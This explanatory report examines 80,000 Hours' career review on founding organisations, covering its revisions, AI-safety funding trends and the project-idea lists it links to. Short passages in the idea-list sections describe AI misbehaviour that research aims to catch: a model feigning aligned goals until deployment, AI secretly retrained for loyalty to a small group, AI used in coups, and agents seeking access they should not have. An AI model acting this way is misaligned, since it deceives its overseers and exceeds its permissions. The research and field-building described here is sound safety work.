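# 80,000 Hours' career review on founding new organisations and the project-idea lists it recommends

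## What the review is and how it has changed

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that advises people on how to use their careers to work on major global problems. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes guides, runs a podcast and a job board, and gives free one-to-one advice. It also publishes about seventy career reviews, each on one career path. *Founding new organisations* covers starting a charity or company that fills a gap in the work on a pressing problem. An older version of the review is titled *Founder of new projects tackling top problems*.

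Both texts open with Moderna, the biotechnology company. Its founders saw in 2010 that new research on RNA could speed up vaccine development and that few companies were working on it. Ten years later, the company was in a position to develop a COVID-19 vaccine within weeks. Both texts then cover the reasons for founding an organisation, eight things a founder needs, and next steps for readers with and without an idea. The review has no project list of its own but links to other people's lists.

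### The organisation and its funder

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, according to *80,000 Hours*, a reference entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. In its early years, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Since around 2015, it has steered people more towards working on problems directly, such as by founding an organisation.

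80,000 Hours remains closely tied to effective altruism. In a recruitment post on the Forum, it said it was the second most common way, after personal contact, that people who get involved in the movement first hear of it. Until May 2025 it belonged to Effective Ventures, an umbrella body for effective altruist projects. When it became independent, its new board included the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism and an Open Philanthropy staff member who had earlier managed 80,000 Hours' advising team.

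80,000 Hours' largest funder is Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By the EA Forum's count, it had given more than $9.8 million by July 2022, compared with about $1.1 million from Effective Altruism Funds and a little under $300,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the next two largest donors. This matters because the review directs founders with bigger projects to Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours discloses the relationship in a note at the foot of both texts.

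### Rating, depth and author

80,000 Hours gives the path its "Recommended" rating. It tells readers who are well suited to the career that it "may be the best way for you to have a social impact". The review is labelled "Based on a medium-depth investigation". The rating and label are the same in both texts.

The label seems about right. The only academic study in the notes is a 2020 article by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues on the ages of successful entrepreneurs. Most of the rest draws on what 80,000 Hours' staff have seen of founders and donors, with links to the organisation's other articles. The review is therefore informed advice from people close to the funders, and its rating is their judgement rather than the result of a measured comparison of founders with people in other careers.

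Benjamin Todd, the president of 80,000 Hours, wrote the review. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography credits it to him, and a first-person passage in both texts is consistent with this. In that passage, the writer says he started 80,000 Hours partly because existing career advice left his own questions unanswered or gave answers that seemed wrong: "I couldn't let people be wrong on the internet". So the review is partly an account of his own experience as a founder. Whether Todd also wrote the later additions is unclear.

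### Dating the versions

80,000 Hours first published the review on 10 November 2021 and last modified it on 10 June 2026, according to its plain-text index of the site. The site's topic archive on entrepreneurship also lists the review as first published in November 2021.

Stafforini's bibliography gives a different date, 20 September 2023, in its entry for Todd (2023), *Founder of new projects tackling top problems*. The most likely explanation is that 80,000 Hours revised the review in 2023 and the bibliography used the newer date. 80,000 Hours often prints a "last updated" date on its articles beside the original one. The topic archive doesn't show a 2023 update, but the archives generally show only one "Updated" entry per article, so a later revision would have replaced it. No source confirms this explanation.

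The review seems to have been revised later, in August 2025. 80,000 Hours' entrepreneurship archive and its *Author archive* for Todd both list a career review in that month. This is very probably the same review, because it is by Todd, is about entrepreneurship and already had a "First published" entry from years before. It is harder to say what changed that month.

The two texts are best dated by their contents, because saved copies of web pages can be much newer or older than they look. The older text has the original title, but it can't be the 2021 original because it includes 80,000 Hours' November 2024 podcast episode with Sarah Eustis-Guthrie, who shut down her own charity. It also uses Open Philanthropy's old name, which suggests a date before November 2025. The newer text uses the name Coefficient Giving, so its final form is from November 2025 or later.

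August 2025 falls within the older text's date range, so that month's revision may have been a light one that produced the older text. Or it may have added most of the new material, with someone updating the funder's name a few months later.

The June 2026 date isn't very informative either, because dozens of other pages on the site have a modification date of 9 or 10 June 2026, apparently from a bulk edit. The new title may well date from then. The site's menu still had the label "Be a founder" in spring 2026, and by the autumn it had "Founding new organisations" and new names for several other reviews.

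| Version | Title | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021, first publication | *Founder of new projects tackling top problems* | 80,000 Hours' topic archive and site index |
| September 2023, probable revision | Same | Date in Stafforini's bibliography |
| Older text, between November 2024 and about November 2025 | Same | Eustis-Guthrie episode; the name Open Philanthropy |
| Newer text, November 2025 or later | *Founding new organisations* | The name Coefficient Giving; site index last modified June 2026 |

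The "In a nutshell" summary has been stable for a long time. It is identical in both texts and matches the abstract in the bibliography word for word.

### What 80,000 Hours added

The two texts are mostly identical. The eight requirements for a founder are the same, and so is the advice to begin with one very small version of an idea. Nearly all the changes are additions, made in a few places.

The largest change of direction is in the advice on for-profit companies. The older text mentioned raising investment as well as donations, and advised that a startup focused only on growth was not the most efficient training for doing good later. The newer text recommends founding a for-profit as a route in its own right, for founders who can find customers willing to pay to address the problem.

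A smaller edit follows from that one. Both texts list reasons why a project may turn out less cost-effective than its founder hopes, such as over-optimistic estimates and the lost value of what staff would otherwise have done. The older list begins by warning that "it may be harder to impress funders than you think". In the newer text, the warning is about exceeding the bar set by existing projects. A new paragraph explains that investors who don't care mainly about impact may never check whether a company does any good, so its founders have to check for themselves. This is an improvement, because the old wording treated the funder's scrutiny as the test, and that test disappears when the money comes from ordinary investors.

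Two additions are about AI. In the first, a paragraph under "Generalist skills", 80,000 Hours tells founders to get very good at working with frontier AI models (the most capable ones available). It describes current models as tutors and expert consultants, and thinks running an organisation may come to resemble managing a large team of AI workers.

The second is a short section on whether building AI applications could be high impact. Its argument runs as follows:

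- Markets will supply most valuable AI applications without help.
- They do badly where benefits are diffuse, long-term or hard to measure, and many of the world's most pressing problems are like that.
- A founder who finds such a gap and builds a tool for it could therefore do a great deal of good, above all with tools for handling problems that AI itself creates, such as aids to decision-making in society.
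- If the tool gets better as AI models get better, it will be most useful in the scenarios where AI advances fastest and the risks are most severe.

The last step is the most interesting because it gives a reason to prefer these tools over projects whose value stays flat as AI improves. But it also assumes that the tool will reach the people who need it in time to help them, and if AI improves quickly, a young organisation has little time to win users. The section is only a few paragraphs long and gives no example of an organisation that has done this, so it is more useful as an introduction to the idea than as a worked example.

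The other additions are resources. There are now eleven idea lists instead of six, and three of the five new ones are about AI. The newer text also includes more funders and incubators, several of them for AI safety. The podcast section grows from four episodes to six, adding Patrick Collison on payments and Tony Xu on the food-delivery company DoorDash. Neither episode is in 80,000 Hours' index of its own shows, so both probably come from elsewhere.

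### The 2025 shift towards AGI

80,000 Hours also changed its strategy while the review was changing. On 20 March 2025 it announced on the EA Forum that it was shifting to focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It published a version of the post on its own blog in April. On its About page, 80,000 Hours now says that most of its focus is on helping people shape the course of AI, because it thinks AI presents the most serious and urgent challenges the world faces.

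The AI material in the newer text is consistent with that shift in both content and timing, but there is no source for the claim that one led to the other. The for-profit material has no special connection to AGI, and the new resources include a list of projects in global health and wellbeing and a programme for founders who plan to give their earnings away. Moderna is still the opening example. None of the six podcast episodes with founders features the founder of an AI safety organisation. Five of the guests work on lead poisoning, vaccination, shrimp welfare, payments and food delivery, and the sixth founded a charity that closed. The review has good links for readers who want help with an AI safety project, but very little about what founding one is like.

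The site's menus show a similar pattern. An older menu lists ten top career paths and puts "Be a founder" below them, under "More promising paths", with software engineering and journalism. This menu dates from September 2023 at the earliest, because it includes skills pages that first appeared then. The site was not consistent, since an older version of its topic archive listed founding among the "Top-recommended careers". By spring 2026, the menu had separate sections for "AI-focused career paths" and "Other top paths", and 80,000 Hours placed founding in the second. It was still there in November 2026.

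The promotion is probably smaller than it looks. Founding gained the word "top" but stayed in the second group, and the review's own rating did not change between the two texts. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours has given AI-specific organisation-building its own pages. In April 2026 it published a review of AI safety field-building, the work of bringing people, money and institutions into that field. In July it published *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, which it files under organisation-building.

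## The argument for founding organisations

80,000 Hours makes its case for people who already have a compelling idea and suit the work. The case has six steps:

1. The most pressing problems have more promising ideas for organisations than people able to carry them out. Founder skills are rare, so someone who has them can do a lot of good by using them.
2. Donors to these problems would often give more each year if more projects met their funding bar, the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which they will fund something. A good enough project can therefore raise millions of dollars fairly quickly.
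3. A founder who finds paying customers can start a company instead. Private investors have far more money than donors, so a company can often outgrow a typical nonprofit. It also leaves donations free for work that no customer will pay for.
4. An organisation multiplies its founder's work. A team with a good system achieves more than one person could, and it can carry on after the founder leaves.
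5. A small chance of a very large success can be worth more than a safe job.
6. Founding builds career capital (skills, connections and reputation that help later), even if the project fails.

The argument depends mostly on the claims that good founders are scarce and donors are willing, which are also the claims that can go out of date. If good founders were plentiful, one more would add little, however much an organisation multiplied their work.

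The for-profit step is the newest and probably the hardest to apply, because it needs customers who will pay to have the problem addressed. Paying customers are hardest to find in the market gaps that 80,000 Hours recommends for AI applications. Where customers pay readily, another company would probably have filled the gap anyway. So the step works best when existing companies have overlooked buyers who want part of the benefit enough to pay for it.

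Tools for understanding AI models may be one such case. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) expected a large market in AI safety because people want to know what happens inside their models. Hobbhahn, who had just started the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also warned that investors eventually want a product. He thought that founders who hide their real goals from investors will end up in conflict with them.

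### What the Moderna example shows

Moderna fits several steps of the argument well. Its founders filled a gap with private money and didn't have to predict COVID-19, because they had backed a method that could work against many diseases. 80,000 Hours thinks Moderna's vaccine has probably saved millions of lives.

But one example can't show how often such bets succeed. 80,000 Hours picked Moderna because it succeeded, and doesn't mention the biotechnology companies that started at the same time and closed.

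The Moderna example also doesn't show what would have happened without the company. BioNTech and Pfizer made a vaccine with the same technology, and US regulators authorised it a week before Moderna's. Without Moderna, the world would have had fewer doses, and some people would have waited longer, but there would still have been an RNA vaccine. Moderna's founding could still have saved a great many lives, though fewer than the total its doses saved. Because Moderna is a company, its history is also not evidence that donors are short of good nonprofits to fund.

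### Five deductions from a project's apparent value

80,000 Hours gives five reasons why a new project may struggle to exceed the standard set by existing projects. These reasons matter just as much to a founder choosing between a project and a job.

- Early estimates are usually too optimistic, and they tend to fall when someone redoes them carefully. Part of the reason is selection: people pursue the ideas with the highest estimates, and some of those are high only by mistake. Pilots also tend to be more cost-effective than the full-size programme.
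- Some of the good would have happened anyway. If a fundraising charity brings in $100, donors would have given part of that money without it.
- Staff could have done something else useful. Their real cost may be much higher than their salaries.
- The project may do indirect harm, for example by creating bad publicity for others working on the same problem.
- Benefits that take a long time to arrive are worth less than benefits now.

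An invented example shows how much these can matter. A manager has five years to work on AI safety. She can take a job at an existing organisation or found a new one with a one-in-ten chance of success. If the new organisation succeeds, it will run for ten years, with someone else leading it for the last five. If it fails, it will close after a year, having spent $300,000, and she will take the job for the remaining four years.

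In the table, $1 of value means the good that $1 does at a project that just meets the funding bar. The figures for the job are net of her salary.

| | New organisation, if it succeeds | Job, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent value of the work | $100m | $3m |
| After overoptimism | $50m (half off) | $2.7m (a tenth off) |
| After counterfactuals | $35m (others would have done 30%) | $0.9m (the runner-up would have done two-thirds) |
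| After delay | $28m (a fifth off) | $0.9m |
| After the organisation's $20m budget | $8m | $0.9m |
| After the value of its staff's other options | $5m | $0.9m |
| After indirect harm | $4m | $0.9m |

Before the deductions, founding looks far better than the job. A one-in-ten chance of $80m (the $100m of work minus the budget), plus the value of probably returning to the job, comes to about $9.9m, compared with $3m for the job alone. After the deductions, founding is worth about $0.8m and the job $0.9m. No single deduction for overoptimism, counterfactuals or delay cuts the benefits by more than half, but the budget stays at $20m as the benefits shrink, so little is left over.

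The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If correcting for overoptimism lowers the first estimate by only a quarter, founding is worth about $2.2m, more than twice as much as the job. If a failing project instead continues for three years at $300,000 a year, founding is worth slightly less than zero. So a founder most needs to know how inflated the first estimate is and how soon they would be willing to close a project that isn't working.

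### Funding from 2021 to 2026

Money was unusually plentiful when the review first came out in November 2021. Four months earlier, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) had put the money committed to effective altruism at about $46 billion, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Donors were giving away only about 1% of it a year. Active membership, at about 7,400, had grown more slowly. Benjamin Todd concluded that the movement was increasingly short of people who could find good ways to spend large sums, run big projects or assess grants. The figures were very rough guesses and covered every cause, not just AI safety.

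More than a third of that $46 billion was the wealth of the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd warned at the time that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%. In early 2022, FTX's philanthropic fund, the Future Fund (2022), had a long list of projects it wanted to help launch, and it offered $5,000 for each new idea it added to the list. That May, *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) called for "judicious ambition" in using the growing funds. FTX went bankrupt in November.

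By September 2023, Hobbhahn found it hard to tell how much money was available for AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical AI safety grants, replied to his post. She said Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but she didn't have time to assess all the plausible proposals. She also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's career development or doctorate. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, similarly said that even with double the donations, the fund would probably support independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organisations.

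These replies weaken the claim about willing donors. A donor with money to spare can still be reluctant to fund a new organisation, because new organisations are riskier and take longer to assess.

Funding has grown a lot since then. Hobbhahn had estimated that the main donors gave high double-digit millions of dollars a year to AI safety. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made $40 million in technical AI safety grants in one year and expected to make more than $130 million the next, apparently 2024 and 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving's AI grants to total around $1 billion that year.

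That figure may be a little high. On a recruitment page, Coefficient Giving says it expects a total of about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

Much more funding may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and in February 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. *AI safety philanthropic capital* predicts that about $6.8 billion a year will be available for AI safety by 2028, when the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion, and that the field won't be able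 to use all the available money until 2033. The forecast may underestimate the field's capacity, because its $0.92 billion limit for 2028 is less than Muehlhauser expected one funder to give out in 2026.

Founders would be unwise to count on this money yet. In *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) urged people to found organisations because billions were on the way. Marcus Abramovitch replied that people who promise to give away large sums rarely follow through, and that an organisation needs money before it can start. The new wealth also depends heavily on the value of AI companies, in the same way that much of the money in 2021 depended on FTX. TNW pointed out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for independent checks on AI.

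Funding prospects are also worse outside AI safety. In another reply to the same post, John Salter said he had talked to about half a dozen founders in global wellbeing. He said all were looking for income from sources other than donors, or accepting that one failed grant proposal would mean closing or laying off most of their staff.

### Are founders, senior staff or money scarcest?

The best evidence for a shortage of founders comes from Muehlhauser. He wrote that dozens of AI projects still needed founders, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Because good applications weren't coming in, his team had begun to identify gaps itself and recruit founders to fill them. This supports both scarcity claims in the review, at least for projects that a large funder already wants. Although the source is a job advertisement, the change in how the team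 works is stronger evidence than the advertisement itself because it takes more effort.

Muehlhauser thought grantmakers were even scarcer, and that with more of them, Coefficient Giving could find more founders. The writer Scott Alexander objected that he could name five good organisations able to use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that an organisation his team rates well can still be short of money, because the extra work might fall below the funding bar, the organisation might want money from other donors, or his staff might not have had time to look at it again. A founder can therefore have trouble raising money even when a donor has more than it can readily spend.

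Some kinds of money are scarce. US charities can use tax-deductible donations for only a limited amount of lobbying, and *We need unhobbled donors* argues that unrestricted political money is hard to find. Some groups also need money with no ties to AI companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, can't accept grants from the OpenAI Foundation.

Employers, meanwhile, report a shortage of senior staff. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, which is for people who could help existing organisations grow, has the same rating as the founding review but is based on a deeper investigation. It cites two surveys of AI safety employers, who had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. 80,000 Hours conducted one of the surveys, which *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) probably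 describes. That article lists great chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, along with people who have policy experience or speak Mandarin.

These surveys can't show whether founders are scarcer, because employers don't advertise for people to start other organisations. Each group reports the shortages it meets in its own work, so employers report too few managers, and funders report too few grantmakers and founders. But many of these roles need the same kind of person, someone with good judgement, management experience and solid knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours notes that people suited to scaling an organisation may also be suited to founding one. On the present evidence, people with this experience are scarcer than money in AI safety, but nobody has shown that founding is usually the best use of their time.

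The shortage doesn't extend to junior researchers. In 2023, Hobbhahn guessed that AI safety had two to twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure included only people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one added those who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He based this guess on his own hiring round and the people he had seen other organisations reject. He argued that new organisations therefore take little away from the rest of the field, since most of the people they hire would otherwise have no job in it.

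That is a good answer to the deduction for what staff could have done elsewhere, as long as the new organisation hires juniors who would otherwise be shut out. It works less well for senior hires. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that technical organisations couldn't take on more juniors, even with funding, because they had too few senior people to supervise them. A new organisation therefore adds places for juniors if its founder can supervise them, but if it has to hire a supervisor from another organisation, it mostly shifts the shortage there.

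### The case for joining an existing organisation

Hobbhahn thought that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organisation, get mentoring and help it grow. He made an exception for AI safety because existing organisations were growing too slowly to take in the available people. One reader replied that they had once favoured expanding existing organisations, which already have managers and systems, but changed their mind after talking to people at several of them. Larger organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of the others.

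Another reader wanted new teams to sit inside existing organisations, because they worried that many independent groups would lead to more leaks of dangerous information and more accidental progress on AI capabilities. A third suggested new university research groups, although probably only professors could start them. Both options would keep some of the benefits of a new team without founding a new organisation.

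Joining an existing organisation also offers some of the benefits that the review cites for founding one. A good chief operating officer multiplies other people's work, as a founder does, and 80,000 Hours gives this as a main reason to take senior management jobs. As for career capital, it concedes in the founding review that many people learn more in a structured job with close mentoring than by starting something themselves.

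The most important answer is that some senior AI safety posts have no good runner-up. Taking an ordinary job often adds little because a good runner-up would have taken it instead. But Muehlhauser wrote that when a strong candidate turns down a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving, the usual result is one fewer grantmaker. In the invented example, if the post would otherwise stay empty, taking the job is worth $2.7m and founding about $2.1m, even though the founder now has a more valuable job to fall back on.

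The case for founding an organisation is stronger when no existing one can fill the gap by growing. For example, a new auditor can provide a second independent opinion, which an existing auditor can't do by expanding. 80,000 Hours advises people to judge whether a gap needs a new organisation by talking to experts, reading widely and studying what grantmakers are asking for.

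## The project-idea lists for AI safety, governance and field-building

80,000 Hours links to other people's lists to give readers "a flavour of what exists", and suggests one-to-one advice for the most promising current ideas. Its advisers may know of ideas that aren't public yet, and they introduce readers to people trying out new projects. The public lists probably leave out some good ideas. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose list 80,000 Hours recommends, left out some of its favourites because they were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky.

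When 80,000 Hours expanded the selection, it kept all six older lists and added these five:

- Research areas in technical AI safety, from a Coefficient Giving request for proposals
- "Open problems in technical AI governance"
- Lukas Finnveden's projects for making transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) go well, other than by working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend)
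- Alexandra Bos's list of lists
- Melanie Basnak's ideas for "meta" projects in global health and wellbeing, which help other charities do more good

Apart from Basnak's, the lists on other problems cover biosecurity (by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley), global health, animal welfare and mental health (by the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship), international development (by 80,000 Hours) and alternative proteins (by the Good Food Institute).

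### Research questions in AI safety and governance

The technical safety list comes from Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* of early 2025, when the funder, now Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on the call in five months. It has 21 research areas in five groups:

- Tests in which one team tries to make an AI system follow a safety rule very reliably, and another team looks for cases where it fails
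- Misbehaviour that current methods may miss, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals until they deploy it
- Ways to use a model's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour
- Theories that could predict AI behaviour without anyone having to understand each model in detail
- Other approaches, including entirely new ideas for aligning AI far more capable than people

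Open Philanthropy drew up the list of areas with its technical advisers. It said the areas leaned towards topics its grant evaluators already knew and were not meant to be the most important in the field. It starred its eight favourites and set a high bar for three areas, including entirely new approaches to alignment, so a founder with an unusual agenda had a harder case to make. Its companion guide for technical people getting started in the field listed about a hundred example projects.

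The call offered seed funding for new research organisations, again with a higher bar and more checks than for other grants. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, with a grace period until 15 July, so the deadline had passed before 80,000 Hours finished the newer text. There may be another call, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with the funder's technical team, mentions drafting part of a future request for proposals and helping new organisations get started.

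*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) is even less like a business plan. It was written for technical researchers and research funders, and it arranges the problems in a grid. The rows are six "capacities", or things that people who govern AI need to be able to do: assess AI systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, secure them, turn goals into concrete requirements, and monitor the wider field. The columns are four "targets": data, compute (the hardware that AI runs on), models and algorithms, and deployment. The first four capacities each have a separate cell for each target, which makes sixteen cells. The last two apply to every target at once.

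The cell for verifying compute is a good example. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers can get around the rules because nobody can reliably tell where a chip is after export. One possible solution is to time how long a chip takes to sign and return a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless another device answers in its place. So chips also need identities that are hard to fake, which could come from using tiny random manufacturing differences as a fingerprint.

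The same cell covers ways to check what a chip has been doing. During training, a developer could save coded snapshots of the model and a record of the run. A computing cluster that both sides trust could then check whether the recorded process would have produced that model. Reuel and colleagues point out that training involves randomness, that a sufficiently trusted cluster would be hard to build, and that the check has to work efficiently for the largest models. They also warn that governments or others could misuse chip monitoring for surveillance.

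The paper lists dozens of example research questions, but it doesn't claim that solutions are feasible or take a position on which policies are desirable. A founder still has to work out who would use a solution, who would pay for it and whether it needs a new organisation. Some of the policy background is out of date. For example, the paper cites a US executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

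In July 2025, Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, proposed a research organisation that would work on topics from this paper, perhaps with a fellowship of three to six months for technical people who want to try the field. The founder would start by choosing a few related topics, asking people who work on them for project ideas and hiring a few researchers. The proposal is concrete enough to start on, but the review doesn't include the list it comes from.

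### Finnveden's projects beyond alignment

Finnveden wrote Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Most of the projects would be valuable even if alignment were guaranteed. The series came out in January 2024, with an update in May 2025, and has four articles:

- Governance during very rapid technological growth
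- Epistemics, meaning how people reach well-founded beliefs
- The possible sentience and rights of digital minds
- Backup plans for misaligned AI, and AI that cooperates well

Finnveden selected the projects by his own judgement and drew heavily on conversations with others. Most are described in informal notes and need more thought before anyone can start on them. Readers can search for tags such as "[ML]", "[Advocacy]" or "[Forecasting]" to find projects that suit their skills.

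The governance article, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), discusses, among other problems, how to prevent coups that use AI. A leader who attempts a coup today needs help from many people, who can refuse. If AI systems do those people's jobs and obey without question, that protection disappears. Finnveden suggests listing cases where an AI's usual sources of authority disagree and deciding in advance what the AI should do. He also suggests controls that stop a small group of staff from secretly retraining a company's AI to be loyal to them, and a right for opposition parties to audit the AI that governments use.

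Another project is to develop international norms for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI very rapidly speeds up its own development. One candidate norm would forbid a country from starting an intelligence explosion unless another country had already done so or most other nations agreed. Researchers would have to work out the details and check that the norm would still help if only some countries followed it.

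A policy researcher could do most of this work at an existing institute. The epistemics article has an idea that more clearly suits a founder, an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions. Choosing the questions and finding people who would act on the answers could be harder than using the AI.

### Ideas for organisations and field-building

Rethink Priorities' June 2023 list of twenty projects is much closer to what a founder needs. The projects aim to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Rethink Priorities was considering them for its own incubation programme.

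Three researchers collected about 300 ideas, roughly four-fifths of them from outside the team. They scored each idea in about two minutes, asked a few experts for feedback, and then spent about half an hour on each of the top 30. The whole process took about 100 hours. They estimated a 40% chance that they would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of research, which would mean dropping about eight of the twenty. A founder can do that research before recruiting anyone.

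Eleven of the twenty projects are about AI, and at least five of those are field-building. Two of the five were among the team's favourites:

- **Help AI researchers move into safety.** Rethink Priorities thought there might be as many as 300 people making AI more capable for each person making it safer. It knew of no programme for researchers who already had experience with the most advanced models. A new organisation could offer them ready-made projects, high salaries and career advice.
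- **Bring more people into AI policy.** Existing programmes mostly served people who were already close to a policy job. The gaps included mentoring for undergraduates, programmes for American conservatives, and programmes separate from effective altruism.

Rethink Priorities thought that either project could do harm if the founders handled it badly, for example by damaging the reputation of AI safety.

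The first project has probably aged better than the list's proposals for finding and training new alignment researchers. Even in 2023, Rethink Priorities was unsure that research groups could take in many more people. Since then, the field has been short of senior people to supervise juniors, and an experienced researcher who moves into safety may soon be able to supervise them.

The review's other field-building lists are less useful for AI. In *Possible gaps in the EA community*, Hutchinson (2021) suggested new effective altruist projects, such as supporting university teaching about effective altruism, and encouraged other people to publish their own ideas. She said she hadn't put much time into the list and didn't claim that any of the ideas were great. The list is nearly six years old, so some of the gaps have probably closed.

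Charity Entrepreneurship also has a list of "meta" ideas. In the older text, 80,000 Hours said the incubator supported such charities. The newer text still links to the ideas but describes the incubator's programmes as covering global health, animal welfare and companies that plan to donate their earnings. Anyone with a meta idea should ask whether the incubator would still support it.

### AI tools for decision-making

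For its own suggestion, AI tools that help society make decisions, 80,000 Hours cites Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. There are three groups of tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security*:

- Tools for understanding and planning, such as assistants that help leaders make sense of a fast-changing crisis and avoid a catastrophic decision
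- Tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation that helps AI companies and countries agree on alternatives to racing each other
- Tools for specific risks

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend that people who work on existential risk put more effort into speeding up the development of such tools, plan for a world where AI makes thinking abundant, and prepare to help automate important work.

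Hazell's list has a more specific example than these categories, a fact-checking tool that could run in a web browser and check claims as people read them. It would show its reasoning, and its makers would publish the code and the results of tests for bias. People can already ask a general chatbot to check a claim, so the founder would need to show that enough users want something more transparent.

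Funding for this kind of work has also become less certain. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on 7 February 2026. Later that month, the funder said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposed projects than it had announced.

### How current the selection is

Apart from later updates to older lists, the newest AI list in the review is from early 2025. Bos's collection, *Impactful Projects and Organizations to Start*, looks like the best source for what the review is missing, but she did her main search in November and December 2022, while looking for something to found. She warns that her coverage from 2023 onwards may be less complete.

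Bos has added some later material, including 2025 calls for work on testing AI systems and on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips that could help enforce rules on how the chips are used. But the review already includes two of her AI-related links, to Finnveden's series and Rethink Priorities' list. Many of the others date from 2017 to 2022, including the Future Fund's, so her collection is more useful for finding a variety of ideas than for learning what AI safety needs now.

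Two newer lists would bring the selection up to date. Hazell's describes ten projects, why each matters and what its first few months could look like. One is a programme to train experienced security engineers to protect AI models from theft. Another is an organisation that looks for misbehaviour by AI agents in real use, for example by setting traps to see whether they seek access they shouldn't have. Hazell stressed that these were personal views and that applicants might not get funding. The ideas also need testing with possible users. One reader doubted that there would be enough demand for Hazell's proposed AI safety communications firm, and preferred founders to do their own communications.

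Chen (2026) based *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* on the premise that AI safety has more and more money but too few good people to hire. Austin Chen works at Manifund, a platform for funding projects, and used the list to invite founders to its new software incubator. The ideas include a single interview whose results go to many employers, a shared application form for funders, and a large introductory conference with a careers fair. Chen called some of the ideas "completely harebrained" but didn't say which. Triplebyte, the company that inspired the interview idea, went out of business.

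Hazell's list was available before 80,000 Hours finished the newer text, and the list's format suits founders better than most of the lists in the review. Chen's list came out on 3 June 2026, a week before the last change to the review recorded in the site index, so timing may explain why the review doesn't include it.

| List | Date | Main contents | What a founder can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
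| Hutchinson | January 2021 | Gaps in effective altruism | Look for ideas, then check that the gap still exists |
| *Impactful Projects and Organizations to Start* | Late 2022, with additions to 2025 | Links to other lists | Browse widely |
| Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | Outlines of projects | Choose one and investigate it further |
| Forethought (Finnveden) | January 2024, updated May 2025 | Mostly policy and research projects | Find a topic, then design the organisation |
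| Reuel and colleagues | July 2024 | Research questions | Find a technical problem, then look for users and funding |
| Open Philanthropy | Early 2025 | Research areas | Plan a research agenda, but not apply to this call |
| Hazell | July 2025 | Plans for organisations | Begin with the suggested first steps |
| Chen | June 2026 | Ideas of very mixed quality | Test demand before building anything |

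Open calls have also become less useful as a guide. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. The funder may open others, but for now it is putting more staff time into looking for gaps itself. Founders therefore have more reason to ask its staff directly what it would fund.

### What became of the listed ideas

Organisations have since moved into several of the gaps that Rethink Priorities described in 2023, but no source credits its list.

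One of Rethink Priorities' favourite projects was to bring AI companies together to agree on safety standards. The month after the list came out, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, which they had probably been planning already. Rethink Priorities also wanted a better database of AI incidents, and noted that the OECD was already preparing one. The OECD now runs its AI Incidents Monitor.

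Another project was support for independent researchers. Rethink Priorities mentioned that an "upcoming project Catalyze" in that area was looking for funding. It was probably an early form of Catalyze Impact, the AI safety incubator that Bos co-founded. If so, the organisation's focus moved from supporting researchers to supporting founders.

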